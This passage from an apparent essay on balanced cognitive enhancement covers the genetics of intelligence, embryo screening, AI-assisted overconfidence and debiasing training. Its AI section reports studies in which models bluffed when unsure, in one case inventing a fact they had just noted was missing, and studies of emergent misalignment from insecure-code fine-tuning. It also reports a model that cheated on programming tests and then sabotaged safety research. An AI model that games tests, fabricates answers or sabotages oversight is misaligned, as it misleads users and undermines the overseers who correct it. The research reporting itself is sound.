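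The paradox also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require imbalance. Autism has many causes, including rare mutations that severely impair the brain. If common variants gave two-thirds of autistic people an average IQ of 103, while rare mutations reduced the average of the other third to 63, the overall average would be about 90 without anyone's abilities interfering with one another. *Phenotypic and ancestry-related assortative mating in autism* reports a result that fits this account. Autistic children had inherited more of their parents' intelligence-raising variants than chance would predict, but the excess was smaller in those with an intellectual disability.

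Other genetic findings do not match Crespi's account. He expects autism to go with better fluid intelligence and with reduced or preserved verbal skill and crystallised intelligence. But *Common polygenic risk for autism spectrum disorder (ASD)* found that people in the general population with more autism-related variants did better on tests of vocabulary and verbal fluency. Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, note that people with Asperger syndrome, a form of autism without delayed speech, tend to have verbal strengths. *Genetic correlates of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism* reports that autistic people with more variants linked to long schooling had higher IQs and fewer of the core features of autism. If such variants caused autism by unbalancing the mind, we might expect people with more of them to have more of these features.

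Crespi admits that it is unclear why very high ability in one area should lower the total score. His hypothesis may still be right about some autistic people, but nobody has shown that raising one component of intelligence causes autism.

### What a genetic correlation measures

Most of the genetic differences in intelligence between people come from thousands of common variants, each with a tiny effect. A genetic correlation describes how the effects of these variants on one trait match their effects on another. If variant *i* changes the first trait by *aᵢ* and the second by *bᵢ*, and if all the variants are equally common and people inherit them independently, the genetic correlation is

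*Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)*.

Here are four variants with invented effects on three traits.

| Variant | Memory | Patience | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −1 |

For memory and patience, the products add up to 4 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 6, and the squares for each trait add up to 10, so the correlation is 0.6. For memory and sociability, the products add up to zero, even though every variant affects both traits. A genetic correlation of zero can therefore mean that two traits share no variants, or that they share many whose effects cancel out.

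In *Bidirectional genetic overlap between autism spectrum disorder and cognitive traits*, Hope, Shadrin and colleagues (2023) estimated that autism and intelligence share about 11,100 variants, which is most of those that affect either. Only 58 per cent of the shared variants affect both traits in the same direction, so the genetic correlation is 0.22. Almost all of the 9,600 variants that influence schizophrenia also seem to influence cognitive ability, according to *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function*.

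The next table gives estimates for several traits. The autism estimate comes from Hope and colleagues, and the others come from Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021).

| Trait | Genetic correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 |
| ADHD | −0.37 |
| Autism | 0.22 |
| Willingness to take risks | −0.35 |
| Preferring a smaller reward now | −0.35 |
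| Conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness | −0.12 to −0.25 |

*Splitting schizophrenia* (Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder from more recent data. The estimate for risk taking deserves some caution, because the paper prints the same number and margin of error for impatience.

Genetic variants that raise ability tend to go with more patience and fewer psychiatric disorders, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence came at the expense of stability. These correlations also suggest that the higher rates of bipolar disorder in some studies of gifted people do not come from a general genetic link with intelligence. Autism is an exception to this reassuring pattern, and so is personality, because the same variants tend to go with being slightly less conscientious and less agreeable.

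In *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders*, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder had negative genetic correlations with fluid intelligence but weakly positive ones with crystallised intelligence. Choosing variants that improve vocabulary could therefore have different side effects from choosing variants that improve puzzle-solving.

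None of this proves that intelligence itself protects anyone, since a variant might help people to reason and separately reduce their risk of schizophrenia. Genetic correlations can also arise when no variant affects both traits. If clever people tend to marry patient people, for example, their children will inherit variants for both. Hope and colleagues note that genetic studies of autism may have included too many people without an intellectual disability, which would exaggerate the link with intelligence.

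### Intelligence and schooling

Researchers often use years of schooling as a substitute for intelligence because it is easy to record. Demange and colleagues had schooling data from 1.1 million people but test results from only about 258,000. Schooling also depends on traits such as curiosity and persistence, whose genetic links differ from those of intelligence.

Demange and colleagues separated the two by subtracting each variant's effect on test performance from its effect on schooling. If a variant adds three weeks of schooling on average, and its effect on test performance accounts for two of them, the remaining week counts as non-cognitive. This non-cognitive part made up 57 per cent of the genetic variation in schooling and was as strongly linked to income as the cognitive part.

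The non-cognitive part went with more patience, a slightly greater willingness to take risks, and a more conscientious and agreeable personality. But it also went with a higher risk of schizophrenia (0.26), bipolar disorder (0.27), anorexia (0.26) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (0.31). Since the two parts are uncorrelated, we can combine them to find the expected genetic correlation between schooling as a whole and schizophrenia:

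*√0.43 × (−0.22) + √0.57 × 0.26 ≈ 0.05*.

The result is close to zero because two opposing associations nearly cancel out. For bipolar disorder, the same calculation gives about 0.16, but the figure for cognitive ability alone is slightly negative. Parents who chose an embryo for long schooling might therefore raise a risk of bipolar disorder that choosing for intelligence would have lowered.

Watson and colleagues found a similar split within schizophrenia. The genetic risk it shares with bipolar disorder was associated with longer schooling (0.11), while the risk specific to schizophrenia was associated with shorter schooling (−0.06). Both were associated with lower IQ.

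Deary and colleagues point out that the subtraction is imperfect. A single short test can't capture all of intelligence, so some of it remains in the part labelled non-cognitive, which still has a genetic correlation of 0.31 with childhood IQ. The traits that help people stay in school can also change. Most of the people in these studies had European ancestry and went to school in Europe or the United States in recent decades, so a score based on their data may be higher for people with traits that suited those schools.

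### Choosing among embryos

A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many variants to predict a trait. Couples who use IVF can have their embryos tested and choose the one with the highest score. The expected gain, in standard deviations, is

*k × r / √2*,

where *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *k* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average. With ten embryos, *k* is about 1.54. The division by √2 is there because scores vary less among siblings than among unrelated people. If *r* is 0.3, the gain is about 0.33 standard deviations, or 5 IQ points.

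Choosing for one trait also shifts any trait that is genetically correlated with it. If *G* is the genetic correlation, and *h₁²* and *h₂²* are the heritabilities of the two traits (the shares of their variation that come from genetic differences), then

*shift in second trait = G × (h₂ / h₁) × gain in first trait*.

For two equally heritable traits, the shift is *G* times the gain. A gain of 5 IQ points should reduce the underlying tendency to schizophrenia by 0.22 × 0.33, or about 0.07 standard deviations. If people develop the disorder when this tendency passes a threshold, and 1 per cent normally do, the risk falls to 0.82 per cent. The table gives results for four conditions, assuming rough starting risks and equal heritability.

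| Condition | Usual risk | After choosing for intelligence | After choosing for schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.82% | 1.05% |
| Bipolar disorder | 1% | 0.94% | 1.15% |
| ADHD | 5% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Autism | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

These side effects are small, and several are welcome. Schooling is less heritable than intelligence, so the same gain in schooling would take a larger genetic change, which would shift the other traits further.

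Parents could also choose for intelligence without raising the risk of autism, which would be a form of balanced enhancement. The genetic correlation between the two traits is only 0.22, so many variants raise one without the other. If the genetics of both traits were known equally well, choosing for intelligence while keeping the risk of autism level would retain √(1 − 0.22²), or about 98 per cent, of the gain in IQ. But parents can only protect traits that have a good genetic score, and nobody has built one for wisdom.

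Companies were already selling such choices in 2025. Nucleus Genomics charged $5,999 to compare up to 20 embryos on disease risks and on traits including IQ. Herasight also predicted IQ and charged up to $50,000. Orchid charged about $2,500 per embryo and concentrated on disease.

Independent geneticists have been more cautious about what parents can expect. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average with the genetic scores available then. In the 28 large families they studied, whose children had grown up, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven. Scores have improved since, but even with an expected gain of 5 IQ points, the chosen child would have only about a 63 per cent chance of having a higher IQ than a random sibling.

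Scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Parents with more of the variants linked to schooling may also provide a home with more books, which makes the variants look more influential than they are. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues found that the direct genetic effect accounted for only about half of the link between their score and schooling. Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that companies selling embryo screening could overstate its benefits for this reason, and that selecting for education could mean choosing an embryo with a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Scores are even less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics judged that polygenic embryo screening was not yet ready for clinical use.

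### Beyond today's range

The gain of seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen hopes for is about 21 times as large as the gain from choosing among ten embryos. If the genetic correlations held across the whole gain, the risk of schizophrenia would fall to about 1 in 18,000, but more than a third of the enhanced people would be autistic. Average conscientiousness or agreeableness could fall by 0.8 to 1.75 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to between the 20th and the 4th percentile. Such a fall could do real damage to self-control and to how people treat one another, although the same variants are also associated with more patience.

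We have little reason to trust these figures, because a correlation describes only the people in the study. A representative sample of 258,000 people would include about 350 people more than three standard deviations above the mean and about eight who are more than four above it. The good mental health of very intelligent volunteers in UK Biobank is evidence only about people slightly beyond two standard deviations above the mean. Millidge makes a similar point about predicting the character of enhanced people.

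Some dangerous combinations of variants may never have occurred in anyone studied. Suppose three variants each raise intelligence, each occurs in one person in 100, and they cause severe psychosis only when someone has all three. About one person in a million would have all three, so a study of 258,000 people would probably include no one who did. Each variant would look entirely beneficial, but a gene editor who inserted every known intelligence-raising variant would give all three to every edited child.

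The link between intelligence and autism might weaken or disappear at higher levels of ability. If people are clever mainly because they carry fewer harmful mutations, removing more of those mutations could make the brain more robust. But if Crespi is right, the parts of a very powerful mind might interact more strongly, and a small imbalance would matter more. Data on people within today's range of ability fit both possibilities.

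Dairy farmers selected cows for milk yield over many generations and raised it far beyond its former range, but fertility declined because the two traits had an unfavourable genetic correlation. In the early 2000s American breeders began to select for fertility as well, and the decline stopped while milk yields kept rising. This is an encouraging precedent for balanced enhancement, but the breeders could easily measure fertility and see the results of each change within a few years. With people, many more children might receive the same edits before anyone knew whether the first generation had grown up with poor judgement.

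## Studies of people assisted by AI and of AI models trained on narrow tasks

Using a chatbot such as ChatGPT can raise a person's score on a reasoning test by more than a standard deviation within minutes, a far larger gain than any pill has produced. This is cognitive enhancement only in a loose sense, because the chatbot does not change the brain. But it lets researchers check whether people's estimates of their own performance rise as much as their scores do.

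### Law-school questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. The researchers estimated that their bias in judging their own performance was about twice that of the earlier group.

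In a second experiment, the researchers recruited their own comparison group and promised a bonus to anyone who estimated their score accurately. The difference in overconfidence disappeared.

| | Correct answers out of 20 | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, attributes the overconfidence to AI, but people without AI were just as overconfident. So AI did not add to overconfidence, whereas modafinil did in very tired people. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush are unusually overconfident, these exclusions made the group without AI look better calibrated than it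 was.

Overestimating one's score by the same amount can also do more harm when the score is higher. Without AI, people got 49 per cent of the questions right and thought they had got 68 per cent. With AI, they got 67 per cent right and thought they had got 86 per cent, an overestimate of 19 points in both cases. Someone who acts only when at least 80 per cent sure would therefore act with AI but not without it, and would be wrong a third of the time.

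People who said they knew more about the technical side of AI overestimated their scores more. They expected higher scores than other participants did, but did not get them. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so self-rated knowledge accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimates. Because participants rated their own knowledge, those who exaggerated what they knew about AI may have exaggerated their test scores too. The result is poor evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

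People can also misjudge how well they would do without help and how much the help speeds them up. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that learners who practise with support tend to overestimate their understanding when they are tested without it. In a 2025 trial, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

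### Effort and unaided skill

People normally learn how skilled they are from the work they produce. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that AI weakens this evidence, because it can supply much of the skill and let a novice produce work that looks like an expert's. Fluent answers may also remove the feeling of difficulty that prompts people to check their work, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026). That review looked only for harmful effects, so it can't show how they compare with the benefits.

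In the first law-school experiment, 59 per cent of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer without checking it. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it, so on average they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

The habit does harm when the AI is wrong. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* (2026) describes research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who proposed the term for handing one's reasoning over to a chatbot. They gave people questions with a tempting wrong answer, like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot answered correctly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when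 it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even though it had misled them on some questions.

Relying on AI can also reduce how much people learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some students at a Turkish high school during mathematics practice. Fernandes and colleagues report that these students did 48 per cent better in practice than students who never had it, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* adds that the students did not notice the decline. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of answers, did about as well in the exam as students without AI. Tech.co's *Yet Another Study Shows That AI Use Makes You Less Knowledgeable* describes a similar experiment in which people who researched a topic with AI learned less than those who used Google, and then wrote less helpful advice about it.

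Most of these results concern skills that people failed to acquire, not skills they lost. A student who lets ChatGPT do the exercises has missed some practice, but may be no worse at mathematics than before. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is AI making us stupid?* that handing thinking over to AI can hinder learning and erode existing skills, depending on how people use it. They suggest that basic mental abilities may be more resilient than particular skills. If so, AI assistance could make someone worse at writing a report without impairing their working memory.

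### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Researchers can also study AI models in place of enhanced minds. Developers can train a model in one ability, then compare its other abilities with those of an unaltered copy. No study of people can make this comparison. It depends on the control over AI that Beren Millidge emphasised when comparing AI with enhanced humans.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this method in *AbstentionBench* to study whether models refrain from answering when they should. For example, if someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight, a good reply would be to ask for the weight. The researchers collected more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer because they leave out a necessary fact, assume something false or ask about something nobody knows. They made some of these questions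 by deleting the information from ordinary mathematics and science problems and keeping only the final question.

The researchers compared two models that had received extra training in step-by-step reasoning with versions that had not. The training improved answers to hard problems, but the models declined to answer unanswerable ones 24 per cent less often on average. This drop occurred even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had concentrated on. Letting a model reason for longer made it more accurate but generally worse at declining unanswerable questions. Sometimes the model wrote in its reasoning that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer.

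This is the clearest known case of a mind-like system getting better at reasoning and worse at one part of judgement. But the 24 per cent figure comes from only two pairs of models, which are now well out of date. The researchers also used another AI model to classify whether each reply counted as declining, and its classifications matched those of human judges only 88 per cent of the time.

The models may still have been able to recognise that the questions were unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal activity of reasoning models differs between solvable and unsolvable questions, even when the models answer both. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models decline more often, though they doubt that this solves the underlying problem. If the information is present but does not affect the answer, the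 training may have changed how models respond to unsolvable questions more than their ability to detect them.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers usually score models in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it will score 64 on average if it guesses and 60 if it says "I don't know".

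| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if a wrong answer costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answers | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

If the chance of being right is *p* and a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays when *p − c(1 − p)* is above zero, which means when

*p > c / (1 + c)*.

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

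*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that most of the tests developers follow most closely reward bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known tests that do this. Training can create the same incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because a lucky guess earns a reward and admitting ignorance never does, the model guesses more. When people rate the answers instead, they often prefer a confident reply to a hesitant one, which has a similar effect.

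Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a group of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models became worse at declining to answer after the stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify as correct. The explanation applies less directly to the two reasoning models, which had learned mainly by imitating other models' worked solutions.

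If scoring causes the guessing, changing the scores should reduce it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small model that almost always answered. The researchers gave it full marks for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. It then declined to answer 55 per cent of the questions in a test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Its wrong answers fell by about two-thirds and its right answers by less than 15 per cent.

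Trainers can overdo teaching a model to say "I don't know", because the model could also earn full marks by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. The loss of judgement therefore seems to result from training only one ability, and training both together can prevent much of it.

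### Guessing in the strongest models

Greater ability has not removed the problem. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that does penalise wrong answers. The test also measures a guessing rate, which the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. For example, a model that gives 10 wrong answers and 10 partial answers or refusals has a guessing rate of 50 per cent.

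In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guessing rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one other model answered more questions correctly. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The next table compares four models on the same version of the test. The figures marked "about" are calculated using the test's overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

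| Model | Right answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

Among these four, the models with more knowledge also have higher guessing rates. But LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of only 8 per cent, so a low rate doesn't require great ability. Developers can probably change the rate a lot through training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also rises from 4 per cent at a medium reasoning setting to 11 per cent when it reasons at length, which is similar to the effect of longer reasoning in AbstentionBench.

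A high guessing rate does not always mean bad judgement. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on the test because it answers so many questions correctly. A model may also give a wrong answer because it has false information, not because it is guessing. Since these are different models from different companies, comparing them can't isolate the effect of increasing ability, and comparing clever people with others has the same limitation.

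Some users think the imbalance goes beyond factual questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, but it resembles the distinction between solving the problems one is given and deciding which problems to solve.

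### Insecure code

Narrow training can also change something that looks like a model's values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with undisclosed security flaws. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave dangerous advice or expressed hostile views, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

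*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. All three kinds of training were equally narrow, and two taught the model to write insecure code. The effect depended on examples that showed an assistant secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

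The experiment did not make the model more intelligent, so it is not evidence that greater intelligence corrupts values. The harmless comparisons suggest that narrow training is usually safe. The result is more relevant to the fear that goals might shift without anyone intending it, since nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving humans.

Later experiments produced the same effect with other training material, including bad medical advice. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment that was closer to ordinary training for ability. Their model learned to cheat on programming tests by making them pass without solving the problem, and it then behaved worse in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did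 not appear. The higher score came with worse values only because the model had earned it in a way it had learned to treat as wrong.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. OpenAI's researchers found internal activity associated with villainous characters, which suggests that the model had begun to imitate them. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the damage.

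### From models to brains

Harm to a model is weak evidence that a person would suffer the same harm. A model's good behaviour comes partly from a fairly short stage of training, and a few thousand examples can reverse it. A person's values develop over decades and involve friends, family and habits, so they may be much harder to change. Reinforcement learning also changes a model directly to increase its score, which can reward bluffing, while a memory drug offers no such reward. People who bluff also lose their colleagues' trust, a penalty that most AI tests leave out.

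A model that shows no harm is equally weak evidence that a person would be safe. Models have no hormones and don't need sleep, and they can't develop the problems that dopamine drugs cause in patients with Parkinson's disease. Companies also test their models and retrain those that behave badly, so the public mostly sees models after many such corrections.

The results are most relevant to people who improve by practising for a score. Exams with no penalty for wrong answers reward students for guessing, just as similar scoring rewards models, and a student who spends years on such exams might keep guessing in situations where a wrong answer does harm. A genetic change that improved a child's memory would not create that incentive, but the child's school might.

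## Attempts to improve judgement and self-control directly

If badly designed exams can teach people to guess, other kinds of practice might teach them to judge well. Balanced enhancement needs some way to improve judgement and self-control so that they can keep pace with a large gain in reasoning.

### Games that reduce bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two computer games and two videos in two experiments, each with about 240 adults. The first game and video dealt with confirmation bias (favouring evidence for the idea one is testing), blaming behaviour on character instead of circumstances, and believing oneself less biased than other people. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour. After each level, the player learns how biased their decisions were and does practice problems. The second game and video covered three other biases.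 The games took about an hour and the videos half an hour.

| | Fall in bias score immediately | Fall after two or three months |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The first game taught people to avoid confirmation bias in three kinds of problem. Players also improved on three kinds it had not taught, though immediately after playing they did slightly better on the taught kinds. Two months later they were still less biased on both the taught and untaught kinds than before playing, and the difference had disappeared. This is encouraging because earlier training often failed to carry over to unfamiliar problems.

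However, everyone in these experiments received some training, so part of the improvement may have come from repeatedly taking similar tests. Repeated testing can't explain why the games worked better than the videos overall. People who watched the videos were better at recognising and naming biases straight afterwards, yet they usually remained more biased than the players. Practice with feedback seems to help more than knowing what a bias is called.

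The first game may also improve decisions outside the laboratory. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, studied 290 business students in Paris who played it either before or after a course assignment. Nobody told the students that the two were connected. The assignment was to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The potential winnings made racing look attractive, but anyone who compared two graphs would see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

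Racing was the wrong choice. Of the untrained students, 72 per cent chose to race, compared with 59 per cent of those who had already played the game. Students who had played it more than six weeks earlier still benefited, though the benefit may have shrunk.

The students had chosen their own training dates, so the more careful ones might have signed up earlier. To address this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within three days of the assignment, before or after, and found a larger difference (48 against 73 per cent). It is harder to rule out that the game simply made people cautious. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing but not significantly more against it, and they were less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence did not statistically account for their choices, but a second assignment in which racing was the right choice would have been a better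 check, because students who had become too cautious would do worse on it. Correcting one bias can do similar harm when another had been offsetting it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that the finding rests on a single field experiment.

### Training forecasters

Forecasting is a harder test of judgement, because nobody knows the answers yet. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, entered a forecasting tournament organised by an American intelligence agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers estimated the chances of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date.

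The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way. People get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe.

The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or with others, and to receive either 45 minutes of training in probability or none. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The table gives average scores for forecasts made during the first year, in the middle two weeks of the period when a question was open.

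| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Working alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Working in a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Training forecasters improved both their calibration and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. In all four years of the forecasting tournament, trained people working alone scored 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones. This is the best evidence that people can learn better judgement, because it comes from large randomised groups and real events. But the volunteers all had degrees and an unusual interest in forecasting, and the tournament did not measure whether they made better decisions in their own lives.

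### Practising self-control

According to a popular theory, self-control is like a muscle that tires with use but grows stronger with practice. If so, someone who spends two weeks brushing their teeth with their non-dominant hand should become better at resisting cake. In *Does self-control training improve self-control?*, Friese, Job and colleagues (2017) combined 33 randomised studies of such training, ten of them unpublished. All 33 studies measured self-control in an activity other than the one people had practised.

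The average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations, which puts a typical trained person ahead of about 62 per cent of untrained people. After corrections for journals' tendency to publish successes, it was between 0.13 and 0.24, or ahead of 55 to 59 per cent. Benefits were larger in studies where the comparison group had nothing to do, so some of the effect may come from people expecting to improve. They were also larger when supporters of the muscle theory had helped to write the study. *Does Self-Control Improve With Practice* reports that six weeks of training had no effect on any measure, even though people did the exercises as asked.

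Teaching people how to handle temptation may work better than making them resist it repeatedly. Friese and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which programmes teaching such skills to children and adolescents improved self-control by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced delinquency by 0.27. Young children can learn, for example, to think about a treat in a way that makes it less tempting.

### Memory training and patience

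Training working memory is closer to unbalanced enhancement, because it raises one ability and researchers can then measure the effect on self-control. In 2011 Warren Bickel and colleagues gave 27 adults in treatment for stimulant addiction either memory training or a control version of it. The trained group became more willing to wait for a larger reward, while the control group did not change. If this result were replicated, it would suggest that improving memory also increases patience.

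Later attempts have given mixed results. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of working memory training* found no significant effect on patience in people taking methadone for opioid addiction. They used drugs less often after the training but did no better on memory tests that differed from the exercises, so something other than better memory, such as greater tolerance of distress, may have helped them. In the second experiment of *Exploring the impacts of implicit context association and arithmetic booster*, people became more patient after the task included only for comparison (P = 0.049). *Working Memory Training Reduces Cigarette Smoking among Low-Income Individuals* (Collado, Felton and colleagues, 2022) reported less smoking among impatient smokers.

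One likely reason for the inconsistency is that the training may not improve working memory in general. According to *A Roadmap for Integrating Neuroscience Into Addiction Treatment*, people get better at tasks similar to those they practised, but there is little evidence that the training improves other abilities or affects drug use. The training also typically takes 19 to 25 days, and many people drop out.

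Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies of ways to make people more patient. They considered the most promising methods to be those that direct attention to the future, such as having people vividly imagine an event in their own lives that would happen at the time the larger reward arrived. But most of those studies measured patience in the same session, so the effect might be gone by the next day.

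### Drugs for moral behaviour

Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement to accompany cognitive enhancement, and mentioned serotonin drugs and oxytocin as possible starting points. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin. The drug made the volunteers less likely to approve of harming one person to save several others, in cases such as pushing a man in front of a train. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where rejection left both players with nothing.

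Neither change is clearly an improvement. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and someone who accepts every unfair offer is easy to exploit.

A later experiment by Crockett and colleagues (2015) used real electric shocks. People on a placebo would give up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare a stranger. People on citalopram would give up about 60p and 73p. They were less willing to cause pain, but in both groups people gave up about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much to spare the stranger as to spare themselves. The drug seems to have increased their dislike of pain in general more than their concern for others.

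Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, has a worse record. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. In the oxytocin group, 45 per cent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 per cent in the placebo group. But each group had only 29 men, so the difference was seven people. In 2016 a Belgian laboratory pooled all its oxytocin experiments, including unpublished ones, and found no reliable effect on behaviour. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated Kosfeld's experiment with 677 participants and a plan registered in advance, and found no effect on trust under the original conditions.

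Even a reliable increase in trust would not necessarily make people behave better, because trust also helps swindlers. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin led Dutch men to favour other Dutch people over foreigners. That result needs the same caution as the others, but it illustrates how a drug could strengthen loyalty without making people fairer. The serotonin experiments have not yet had a replication as large as the one for oxytocin.

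### Why programmes favour what they can score

Psychologists have spent more than a century improving tests of reasoning, and a good intelligence test has a reliability above 0.9. Tests of rationality are much newer. In 2016 Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a set of about 20 tests covering probability, overconfidence, myside bias and other parts of rational thinking, in a book subtitled *Toward a Test of Rational Thinking*. Tests of a single bias can be noisy. Morewedge and colleagues' anchoring scale had a reliability (here, how well its questions agreed with one another) of only 0.52 to 0.62.

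Forecasting is an exception, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that the skill of 743 forecasters was surprisingly consistent over two years. Forecasting skill is therefore a good measure of one part of judgement, though only for questions that have a clear answer within a reasonable time, which excludes decisions such as whether to have children.

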